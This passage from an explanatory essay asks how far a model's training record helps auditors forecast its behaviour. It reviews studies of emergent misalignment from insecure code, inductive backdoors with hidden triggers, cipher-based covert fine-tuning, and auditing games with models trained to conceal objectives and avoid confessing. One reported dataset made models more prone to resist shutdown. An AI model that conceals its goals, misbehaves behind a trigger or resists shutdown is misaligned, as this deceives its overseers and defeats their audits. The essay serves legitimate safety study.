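The numerator is the gap between the target value 1/τ and the value the goal object already has. The formula closes this gap and divides the increase among the object's features according to their saliency. Geometrically, it moves w by the shortest route to the flat surface, or hyperplane, on which the goal has its target value. Mathematicians call such a move a projection, and a second stage of training is a projection onto a second hyperplane. (If there is a distractor, the steps also lower the value of its features, and this simple formula no longer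 applies.)

Brown and Young note a resemblance to the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning. If a dog already expects food when a bell rings, and the experimenter then starts switching on a light with the bell, the dog learns little about the light because there is hardly any difference between the food it expects from the bell and the food it gets.

The method has 57 adjustable parameters, 55 in S plus τ and a starting value for w. Brown and Young fitted them to the observed choices of many agents and used the same values for all of them. The forecaster doesn't need to observe the agent in question, but someone must have observed others like it, just as the auditor used twenty refund policies to predict the behaviour of another one trained in the same way.

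The fitted numbers agree with the patterns in the agents' behaviour. The estimate of how strongly training on a feature raises its own value was 8.88 for crosses, 4.52 for red and 1.59 for black. Some effects between features would have been hard to guess from a verbal description of the training. For instance, training on diamonds raised the value of circles, and training on crosses lowered the value of rings.

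### A red cross and a black ring

A smaller version with invented numbers can be worked out by hand. Suppose there are four features, in the order red, black, cross and ring, and S is a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 2 and 2. Training then affects shapes more than colours. Let the target value 1/τ be 4, and let every entry of w start at zero.

An agent trains on a red cross, so φ = (1, 0, 1, 0) and Sᵀφ = (1, 0, 2, 0). The squared length of Sᵀφ is 1² + 2² = 5, and the gap is 4 − 0 = 4. The formula gives

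w = (4/5) × (1, 0, 2, 0) = (0.8, 0, 1.6, 0)

Multiplying by S again gives 0.8 for red and 3.2 for cross, which add up to the target of 4. A black cross is therefore worth 3.2 and a red ring 0.8. If the agent reaches one of the two, the probability that it is the black cross is 1 / (1 + e^−2.4), or about 92 per cent. Each object shares exactly one feature with the goal, so a list of training-compatible goals would not have favoured either. The forecast favours the black cross because it includes a fact about how this kind of network learns.

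Now the agent has a second stage of training, on a black ring. The ring and the colour black are both worth nothing so far, so the gap is again 4, and the formula adds 0.8 for black and 3.2 for ring. It leaves the values of red and cross alone. A forecaster who knew only about the last stage would start from zero and get different values for three of the four objects:

| Object | After red cross only | After red cross, then black ring | Forecast from the last stage only |
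|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Black cross | 3.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Red ring | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Black ring | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the agent meets a red cross and a black ring together, the forecaster who knows the whole history expects it to choose each about equally often, while the forecaster who knows only the last stage expects it to choose the black ring about 98 per cent of the time. Both expect the agent to do well on the task it was last trained for, so testing it on that task would not show which forecaster was right.

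The order of the stages makes no difference in this example because the red cross and the black ring have no feature in common, but it would matter if they did. Suppose an agent trains on a red ring and then on a red cross. After the first stage, red is worth 0.8 and ring 3.2. The red cross is therefore already worth 0.8 when the second stage begins, which leaves a gap of only 3.2. The formula adds 0.64 to red, bringing it to 1.44, and gives 2.56 to cross. Red has gained from the repetition, while cross is worth less than the 3.2 it would have had without the earlier stage. With the stages reversed, cross would be worth 3.2 and ring 2.56. Offered a black cross and a black ring, the agent would choose the ring about 65 per cent of the time after the original order and about 35 per cent after the reverse.

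Brown and Young observed these same patterns in their agents, including no strong order effect when the two goals had nothing in common.

### How good the forecasts were

Brown and Young measure the error of a forecast by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from what the agent did. Each pair of objects has three possible outcomes (one object, the other or neither). If p is how often an outcome happened and q is its forecast probability, the loss is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the three outcomes. A perfect forecast has a loss of zero.

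They compared the method with three simpler forecasters. A memoryless one uses only the last stage of training, an order-blind one uses both stages but ignores which came first, and a third gives every outcome the same probability. The table also shows how often each forecaster correctly identified the object that an agent preferred. The three-way accuracy uses the outcomes as recorded, and the two-way accuracy excludes attempts in which the agent reached neither object.

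| Forecaster | Loss, all agents | Loss, held-out training histories | Loss on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents | Preferred object right, three-way | Preferred object right, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1532 | 0.1851 | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| Order-blind | 0.1534 | 0.1554 | 0.2018 | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Memoryless | 0.2041 | 0.2073 | 0.2644 | 77.28% | 71.69% |
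| Equal probabilities | 0.3679 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | – | – |

The percentages somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because they come from the same agents whose choices Brown and Young used to fit it. They also set aside a quarter of the training histories at a time, fitted the method to the rest and forecast the agents it had not been fitted to. They report only a loss for this test, but at 0.1532 it is hardly worse than the 0.1513 for all agents, so the percentages would probably not have dropped by much. The method had little room to memorise its data, since it had only 57 adjustable numbers to fit about 82,000 combinations of agent and pair.

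No forecast of this form could have reached a loss of zero, since the loss was still 0.1247 when Brown and Young fitted the value of each colour and shape directly to each agent's own choices. Equal probabilities gave a loss of 0.3679, so using the training history could have reduced the loss by at most 0.2432. Latent policy gradients achieved 89 per cent of that reduction, and the memoryless forecaster achieved 67 per cent. Earlier stages of training therefore carried information about the agents' preferences that the last stage did not. An auditor whose record began with the final round of fine-tuning would have made noticeably worse forecasts for these agents, even if the record was accurate.

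Order contributed much less. The order-blind forecaster was almost as good as the full method, except when both had to predict two-stage agents after being fitted only to one-stage agents. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real but fairly small effect on preferences, and that their method may not capture it fully. Knowing the order slightly improved forecasts of behaviour in the mazes, whereas Mutlu had not tested whether it helped to predict the behaviour of the digit networks.

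The test on two-stage agents is the most impressive result for an auditor, who will often face a combination of training stages that nobody has studied. The method was fitted only to the effects of single stages, yet its loss was about half the loss from assigning equal probabilities. When fitted only to agents trained without distractors, it did similarly well on agents trained with them, with a loss of 0.1535.

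### Forecasting an agent or testing it

An auditor who could run one of these agents in a few mazes would have little need for its training history, because direct testing predicted an agent's choices better. Brown and Young fitted scores to an agent's own choices in 207 pairs, and those scores correctly predicted its favourite in the other 69 pairs 89.73 per cent of the time. On the comparable two-way measure, forecasts from training history were right 79.03 per cent of the time, even though they were checked on the same data used to fit them.

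Brown and Young did not compare an auditor who has only the test results with one who also has the history, which would be the more interesting comparison. If the 207 pairs already reveal almost everything about an agent's preferences, the history would add little. It might add more if the auditor had time for only five pairs, or if she could not set up the situations that worried her. The experiment shows that history is informative to someone who knows nothing else about the agent, but it does not show how quickly that advantage disappears as she learns more.

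Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Two agents whose training differed only in the seed might have different preferences, but a forecast based on the sequence of goals would be the same for both. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the choice of seed and how much from faults in the method. Brown and Young reply that many of their training sequences mirror one another, for example with red in place of blue, which partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. That gives some assurance about averages across agents, but less about any individual agent.

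All the agents also had the same kind of network and the same training algorithm, and neither stage was long by the standards of large models. Image networks of this kind are known to favour shape over colour, so the fitted saliencies would not carry over to a different architecture, although the procedure for fitting them might. Brown and Young mention that much longer training could weaken both the preference for salient features and the influence of earlier goals, which would make an early stage matter less to a forecast than it did here.

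The biggest difference from an ordinary audit is that Brown and Young knew in advance which features could matter. They had built every object from one colour and one shape, and they assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Adding terms for combinations of features, while leaving out the effects of one feature on another, made the method's forecasts slightly worse, with a loss of 0.1605. This suggests that a sum was a reasonable choice for these mazes. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model's training text, and such models sometimes generalize from features that their developers had not considered. A forecaster could know every training document and still leave out the feature that turned out to matter. Similarly, someone who described CoinRun's training levels without mentioning where the coin was would have had no reason to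 expect the policy to run past it.

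## How much a training record leaves open

An auditor could have a complete and accurate description of a policy's training data and still forecast its behaviour badly. Training on the same data can produce policies that behave differently, and she may be wrong about what policies learn from data of that kind. Someone could therefore accept the forecasts for maze agents and still doubt that training history helps much in predicting how a language model will behave.

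### A hundred networks from one recipe

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, a hundred times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer. All hundred scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new examples of the same kind. But their scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence follows from the other.

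An auditor with only the training data would have made the same forecast for every copy. Even if she had guessed the average score on these pairs, 19 per cent, the copies' scores would still have varied around her forecast, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

She could have done much better with passive sentences. No copy scored above 4 per cent on pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". The test included such pairs because its designers expected networks trained on this data to label one sentence as following from another if it reuses the same words. That forecast was right about every copy on passives. On the sentences about the doctor and the lawyer, it was right about most copies but wrong about the best ones.

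D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from faults that the training data makes hard to avoid. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis so well in the training images that a network needed to use them to get the best possible score. An auditor who knew about the marks could expect the same fault in any successful network trained on those images. But if the data leaves a choice open, knowing the data doesn't help her predict which option a particular network learned.

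D'Amour and colleagues trained one kind of image network 50 times with different seeds. The networks averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on pixelated ones. The researchers also trained a hundred networks based on BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. All were about equally accurate. The researchers then measured how strongly each network associated various jobs with women, and compared this with how many women do those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks. An auditor worried about stereotypes could not have worked out from the training data where in that range a particular network fell.

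### Seeds in newer models

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models that differed only in their seeds. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text identified the cities only by codes, so each model had to infer the map from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. The models' accuracy on the test ranged from 7 to 50 per cent.

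After their initial training, the models had losses within a 5 per cent band. Only 15 of the 278 later got 30 per cent or more of the mixed questions right, and the tenth of the models with the lowest losses contained just two of them. The top tenth by a simple measurement of internal activity, taken before fine-tuning, contained seven. This supports the sceptic who would rather study the weights than the history, although the measurement still missed more than half of the 15.

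A complete record would include the random seed, but the seed would be useless to an auditor who couldn't repeat the whole run, because nobody knows a rule that connects seeds with behaviour. Yang and Park looked for a simpler pattern by combining the starting weights of some runs with the data order of others. Keeping either one from a good run while changing the other did not reliably produce another good run.

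The evidence on larger models is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores varied greatly among models with 1.3 billion weights trained with eight different seeds, even when the data came in the same order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million weights, and found that training mostly went the same way, apart from a few outlying runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models with different seeds come to agree more closely on next-word probabilities late in training, whereas smaller ones never do. The BERT copies also agreed closely on ordinary examples, so this sort of agreement may not extend to unusual inputs.

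Because policies vary with the training seed, a training record supports a range of forecasts. The range is narrow for passive sentences and wide for the doctor and lawyer example, and an auditor can tell little about its width from the record of a single run. When 18 of the company's 20 refund policies made up order numbers, she could be fairly confident that the next one would too, but only because she knew how the others had behaved.

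### Insecure code

An auditor may also be mistaken about what a kind of training usually does. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment with an unexpected result, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, reports that about 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, and 65 per cent when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

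Betley and colleagues also trained models on two other datasets. One had secure code in its answers, and the other had exactly the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests. A training record that described only the answers would therefore have supported the same forecast for two models that behaved very differently. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request mattered because someone can write insecure code for a teacher without meaning harm.

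*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that insecure code raised the rate of deception by 23.1 percentage points. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) got similar results from incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

But many models show the effect weakly or not at all. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 openly available models became misaligned consistently across seeds. The measured rates also depend on which questions researchers ask, which model judges the answers and where they set the threshold (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that some of the apparent misalignment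 may come from superficial features of the datasets and tests. An auditor who reads that a model's training included insecure code should take the possibility of broad misbehaviour seriously, but she would need to know which model it was to estimate how likely that misbehaviour is.

### Forecasts made in advance

People often call the insecure-code result surprising, but that is hard to check afterwards. A fairer test is to show researchers some training data and ask them to predict its effects before they learn the results. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, using datasets they had generated for it. Each dataset contained about 150 questions and answers, and fine-tuning a small model on it made some unrelated behaviour more common, such as encouraging drunk driving or writing as if it were the nineteenth century.

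Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples from these datasets and chose one behaviour from a list of eight that they thought the training would produce. They were right 63 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because most of the datasets produced several of the behaviours. A leading language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86 per cent of the time.

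About two thirds of the datasets in the study made models more likely to resist being shut down, so someone who answered "shutdown resistance" every time, without reading anything, would have done at least as well as the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave the same answer when it missed the behaviour a dataset was designed to produce. On those intended behaviours alone, the researchers scored 21 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

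Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets whose effects were difficult to guess, so the researchers had a harder job than most auditors, and the study can't show how often people misjudge ordinary training data. But surprises also occur outside such studies. Ye and colleagues report that a dataset about business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and that this was discovered only after the model's release.

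### Old bird names and a short biography

Another paper by Betley and colleagues, *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), gives several more examples. Fine-tuning a model to use outdated names for birds made it behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers to personal questions, with the answers chosen to match Adolf Hitler's biography. One gave Wagner as a favourite composer. Someone checking the 90 answers one at a time would have had little reason to object to them.

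All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Without that format, the trained model said it was ChatGPT and behaved normally. When Dubiński and colleagues asked its name using the format, it said it was Hitler 31 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent of its answers to other questions were misaligned.

In an inductive backdoor, a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalizing from training data that contains neither. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. An auditor could search the training data for both the date and the murderous goals and find neither.

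### What an auditor adds to the record

A training record changes a forecast only with the help of some theory about how models generalize. If T is such a theory, B the behaviour and H what the auditor knows about the history, then

P(B | H) = Σ P(B | H, T) × P(T)

The sum covers every theory she considers. Suppose that before 2025 she had two theories about fine-tuning on insecure code. According to the skill theory, a model just learns to write insecure code, and the chance of broad misbehaviour is 1 per cent. According to the character theory, it also comes to act like someone who would write such code without saying so, and the chance is 90 per cent. If she gave the character theory a probability of only 2 per cent, her forecast was

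0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.028

Once she learns that the model misbehaved, the probability of the character theory rises to 0.018 / 0.0278, or about 65 per cent. Suppose she next reads the record of a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and each theory gives broad misbehaviour the same probability as before. She would now put the chance of broad misbehaviour at about 59 per cent. A year earlier, she would have put it at about 3 per cent after reading a similar record.

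The experiment with the teaching requests would shift her view further, because the code was the same and the skill theory doesn't explain the difference. In practice there are more than two theories. Ye and colleagues list explanations based on the characters a model can adopt, on ordinary learning from data and on the geometry of a network's internal states. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. Auditors who favour different explanations could read the same accurate record and make different forecasts.

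### Misbehaviour behind a cue

To test whether enough good training data dilutes the bad, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. One in five was a fish recipe with a poisonous ingredient, and the others were harmless and contained no fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

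Mixing insecure code with helpful conversations gave similar results. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. Instructing the model to write its answer as Python text raised this to 25 per cent. In another experiment, a misaligned model was trained on 10,000 examples of good conversation. It then passed the standard tests, but still gave misaligned answers about 0.4 per cent of the time with the Python instruction.

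Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. It resembles a backdoor, except that nobody plants it. They also found it in models trained on the insecure code for teachers, which had seemed harmless in the original experiment. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompts mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 per cent.

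Forecasts based on dilution or on the standard tests would both have been too optimistic about all these models, but testers can at least use the training record to decide what else to try. Few would think of asking about fishing trips unless they knew about the fish recipes. As Dubiński and colleagues remark, someone who doesn't know what the bad data was is unlikely to guess the cue, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

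Some cues would be hard to guess even from the record. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with an added instruction in training, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", so that the model might treat the odd answers as a response to the instruction. In nine of ten runs, this largely or completely stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when the instruction was absent. But similar instructions could bring the behaviour back, and so could the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The effect also varied with the seed. When told "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90 per cent of the time. An auditor with the record would have thought to try instructions about roleplaying, but she would still have had to test each model.

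### Numbers from a model that likes cats

Even the full text of the training data can lack the facts needed to predict what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and Yang and Park note that it works only when teacher and student were made from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the original weights. The numbers alone might not reveal the obsession, so a useful training record would also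 have to include which model wrote them, what that model had been told to do, which base model the student came from and how the developers fine-tuned it.

### The next surprise

A defender of historical evidence can reply that these surprises show only that people made bad forecasts, and that each one improves the next forecast. Since 2025, an auditor who finds insecure code in a training record has had a reason to test the model's medical advice. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic used what it learned about the business-skills data to improve the training of its next model, Opus 4.8.

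Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether such lessons carry over to new cases. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. A forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given misbehaviour. The researchers tested it only on datasets and models left out of its training, and these models were stronger than the ones it had learned from.

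Chen and colleagues scored forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while the researchers' own system scored 0.80. Their system uses a language model to inspect the dataset and rate how strongly it encourages each kind of misbehaviour. A simple formula, fitted to earlier training runs, then combines these ratings with how common each misbehaviour has been and how prone the target model already is to it.

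The formula relies mostly on the strongest rating a dataset receives for any kind of misbehaviour, even if the question is about another kind. Chen and colleagues included this because earlier work on emergent misalignment had found that training on narrow bad data can make a model bad in general. Earlier forecasts had not anticipated that finding, but it helped to improve later forecasts about models and datasets that nobody had used at the time of the discovery.

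The improvement is real but limited. The misbehaviour increased in about 22 per cent of the test cases. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), someone who knew that percentage and forecast it every time would have scored 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.172. Chen and colleagues' system scored 0.134, and a perfect forecaster would score zero. Most of their datasets also contained some kind of misbehaviour that the system could detect, so a dataset without any, such as the old bird names, would be a harder test.

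Forecasters may be able to use more than the text of the data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that predicted, before fine-tuning, that a model would show a trait involving pandas 23 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 63 per cent, but the method came closer than searches of the data for keywords and related meanings, which had predicted zero. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

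All these methods start from a behaviour that somebody has thought of. Chen and colleagues leave unknown kinds of misbehaviour to future work, and suggest hiding some kinds from a forecaster to test whether it can still identify a dangerous dataset. In terms of the earlier formula, an auditor can reserve some probability for theories she hasn't thought of, but she has no P(B | H, T) to multiply it by. She can learn from past surprises that narrow training sometimes has broad effects, and so be less confident that a model is safe, but she still won't know whether to ask it about birds or about business.

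An auditor who has the training data can train a small model on it and check for side effects. Ye and colleagues found their datasets with a model of 1.7 billion weights and then tried them on five others, the largest about eight times that size. The intended side effect appeared in all five models for 72 per cent of the datasets. Among the datasets whose effects language models had predicted least well, however, the figure was only 53 per cent, and some effects failed to appear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. The auditor also has to ask the small model the right questions. If she never asked it what year it was, she could fail to notice that it answered as if it were the nineteenth century, just as she could with the large model.

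## What auditors gain from seeing the training data

An auditor with both a trained model and its training data can use each to decide what to look for in the other. She may find a strange document and ask the model about it, or notice strange behavior in the model and search the data for its source. To test this, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a particular objective and asked other researchers to discover it.

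### Chocolate in an omelette

Marks and colleagues invented a list of 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make. According to the list, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for omelettes, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. A language model then wrote fake paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs about these mistakes, which a fictional Oxford study had supposedly catalogued. The researchers trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents.

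Next the researchers used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit 47 of the mistakes. They excluded conversations where the other five could come up from the fine-tuning examples. The trained model exploited those five too, along with new mistakes described in its prompt. A model that had the same training without the documents exploited both kinds much less. On the dispositional definition, then, the first model had the objective of pleasing reward models, and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

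Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. They had to explain why it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. A team was counted as correct if it attributed this habit to the errors of reward models and named more than 90 per cent of those errors.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 | Yes |
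| 2 | Weights and data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | Over 70 | No |

The data included 4.5 million text sequences, about one in 10,000 of which came from the fake documents, along with about 70,000 fine-tuning examples and 10,000 from reinforcement learning. The training record was incomplete because the researchers had removed the episodes that taught the model to hide its objective. They also admit that their one-sentence account of how they made the model was slightly misleading about the order of the stages.

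### How the teams worked

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into a large number of features. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the training texts on which it is most active, so this method also relied on the data. One researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the features that became active. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one whose texts were the fake documents. The other researchers had barely started, so the organisers split what they had planned as a single team in two to let everyone who had not seen the solution continue. Team 1's short time is therefore partly a result of how the teams were formed.

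Team 2 took a longer route. They chatted with the model and listed its habits, such as recommending a film at the end of an unrelated answer, then found a feature that was active when the model changed the subject this way. A related feature led them to a few dozen fine-tuning examples in which the organisers had forgotten to delete some private notes. When the team eventually gave the model a list of its own habits, the eighth most active feature led them to the fake documents.

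Team 3 started many of the model's replies with words to the effect that it was planning its answer and must remember not to mention something. The model's continuations kept mentioning reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when another search succeeded. Someone had noticed the name Carlos Mendoza in a reinforcement-learning example and looked for it elsewhere. This was lucky, because the language model that wrote the fake documents happened to use that name often, and a real audit could not count on that.

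Team 4 came close when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but it never found the cause and identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. Marks and colleagues think the team had too many hypotheses to consider. For instance, it could not rule out that somebody had trained each behaviour separately. With the training data, the team could have ruled that out for many of the behaviours, because the data contained no examples of them.

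### What the fourth team lacked

Team 4 had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure does not show which of them it needed. Team 3 is a more informative comparison because it was allowed to use the weights but interacted with the model only by sending prompts and reading replies, so the main difference in what the two teams used was the data. But Team 4's members also came from outside Anthropic, and with one team for each kind of access, a lucky guess could have reversed the result. Anthropic says in its summary that access to the data "proved crucial", but also warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

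The data was also unusually useful to auditors. Marks and colleagues later searched it by meaning, using the sentence that Team 1 had given the model, and one of the fake documents came twentieth in the results. An auditor could have learned about the supposed errors of reward models without using the model, by reading twenty texts, and then asked the model for the rest. Real training data is unlikely to contain essays about what is wrong with the resulting model. It is more likely to contain thousands of examples that each push the model slightly in some direction, and a search for suspicious topics might find none of them.

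Later work on the same model has the same limitation. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with automated auditors, and reports that interpretability tools and searching the data by meaning mattered most for winning. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model on the same fake documents and were more successful at teaching it not to reveal its secret. Marks and colleagues had got their model to reveal its secret in 11.4 per cent of attempts by having it continue a text about "the assistant" instead of answering as the assistant, but that technique almost never worked on the new model. An auditor who could only prompt the new model and read its replies would presumably find the game even harder than Team 4 did, although nobody has run the game with this model.

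### Changing only the data

A cleaner test would give two auditors the same access to a model but show only one of them the training data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) comes close to this. It considers a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, where a customer could remove a model's safeguards using a dataset in which every example looks harmless. The researchers prepared eight models with published attacks of this kind and five with ordinary data. An automated auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4 rated how dangerous each model was, from 0 to 10, and the researchers repeated every audit 20 times.

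Guessing would achieve an AUROC of 0.5. The last column gives the share of audits of harmful models that raised the alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms in 5 per cent of audits of harmless models.

| What the auditor could use | AUROC | Harmful models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model, before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 6.9% |
| The training data | 0.849 | 43.1% |
| Questions and data | 0.788 | 40.4% |
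| Questions, data and a harmfulness test adapted to the data | 0.865 | 57.6% |

An auditor that could only question the model did little better than chance, while one that also had the training data did much better. The data helped mainly by suggesting what to ask. In one attack, the model had been taught a cipher and gave harmful answers only to requests written in it. The auditor worked out the cipher from three training examples, wrote a harmful request in it and decoded the reply. For another model, which had a backdoor, the auditor found the trigger in the data and tried it. Without the data, it would have had to guess the cipher or the trigger, which was an arbitrary string of characters.

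More surprisingly, the auditor did slightly worse with both the training data and the chance to question the model than with the data alone. Egler and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and that a determined questioner can get a harmless model to misbehave, so more access also led to more false alarms. Some of these alarms may have been reasonable, because one of the five "harmless" models had been trained on the insecure code written for teachers, and Dubiński and colleagues later found that such training can leave a model prone to misbehave when a cue appears. The drop could also be due to which models the researchers chose, since there were only 13.

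The results concern deliberately harmful fine-tuning, which is narrower than a model's goals. The auditor also never had the weights, so the comparison is a reply to people who would question the model instead of reading its history, but not to people who would study its weights instead. In the game of Marks and colleagues, every team with the weights also had the data. Neither experiment shows how much the data adds for an auditor who is already using the weights as well as she can, which is what conditional usable information measures.

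Reading the data also has limits. The model that Egler and colleagues' auditor detected least often was trained on number sequences written by a misaligned teacher. *From Data to Behavior* reports a more extreme case, in which people and language models screened a dataset to remove anything related to Ronald Reagan. Fine-tuning on the remaining data raised the rate at which a model named him as its favourite leader from 9.4 to 98.4 per cent. As in the panda experiment, searches of the data had predicted zero. The paper's own method predicted 22 per cent, even though the paper reports the best of several settings. The method also predicted that a similar dataset would increase the model's preference for New York City, but the preference fell from 75.8 to 3.4 per cent.

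### How much a clean audit is worth

Knowing how developers trained a model can also help an auditor judge her own tests. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for practising audits. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on conversations that displayed these behaviours and the other half on documents that described them. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One only showed a model good examples of concealment, while the other also penalised examples of confession.

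An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, none of which included the training data. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if at least one was right. On average, it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the models that had learned from documents and from good examples of concealment, but only 22.2 per cent of the time with those that had learned from conversations and from penalties for confessing. Both groups had the same 14 hidden behaviours.

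The choice of tools mattered much less for the harder group. Having the model continue many plain-text passages written by a second model exposed 86.6 per cent of the behaviours in the easier group. In the harder group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse. Even before any training in concealment, how a behaviour was trained into a model affected how often the model confessed to it. Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions in about 51 per cent of tests for models trained on documents and 9 per cent for those trained on conversations.

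Suppose an auditor puts the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour at 20 per cent and her audit finds nothing. If m is the chance that the audit would miss such a behaviour, and an audit of an innocent model never finds one, the probability becomes

P(hidden | nothing found) = 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

For the easier group, m is 0.487 and the probability falls to about 11 per cent, or to 3 per cent with the best tool. For the harder group, m is 0.778 and the probability falls only to 16 per cent. An auditor who knows how the developers trained the model can therefore tell whether a clean result should reassure her, even if she doesn't know what behaviour to expect. Without that knowledge, she would have to average over the possibilities and could easily put too much trust in a tool that had worked well on easier models.

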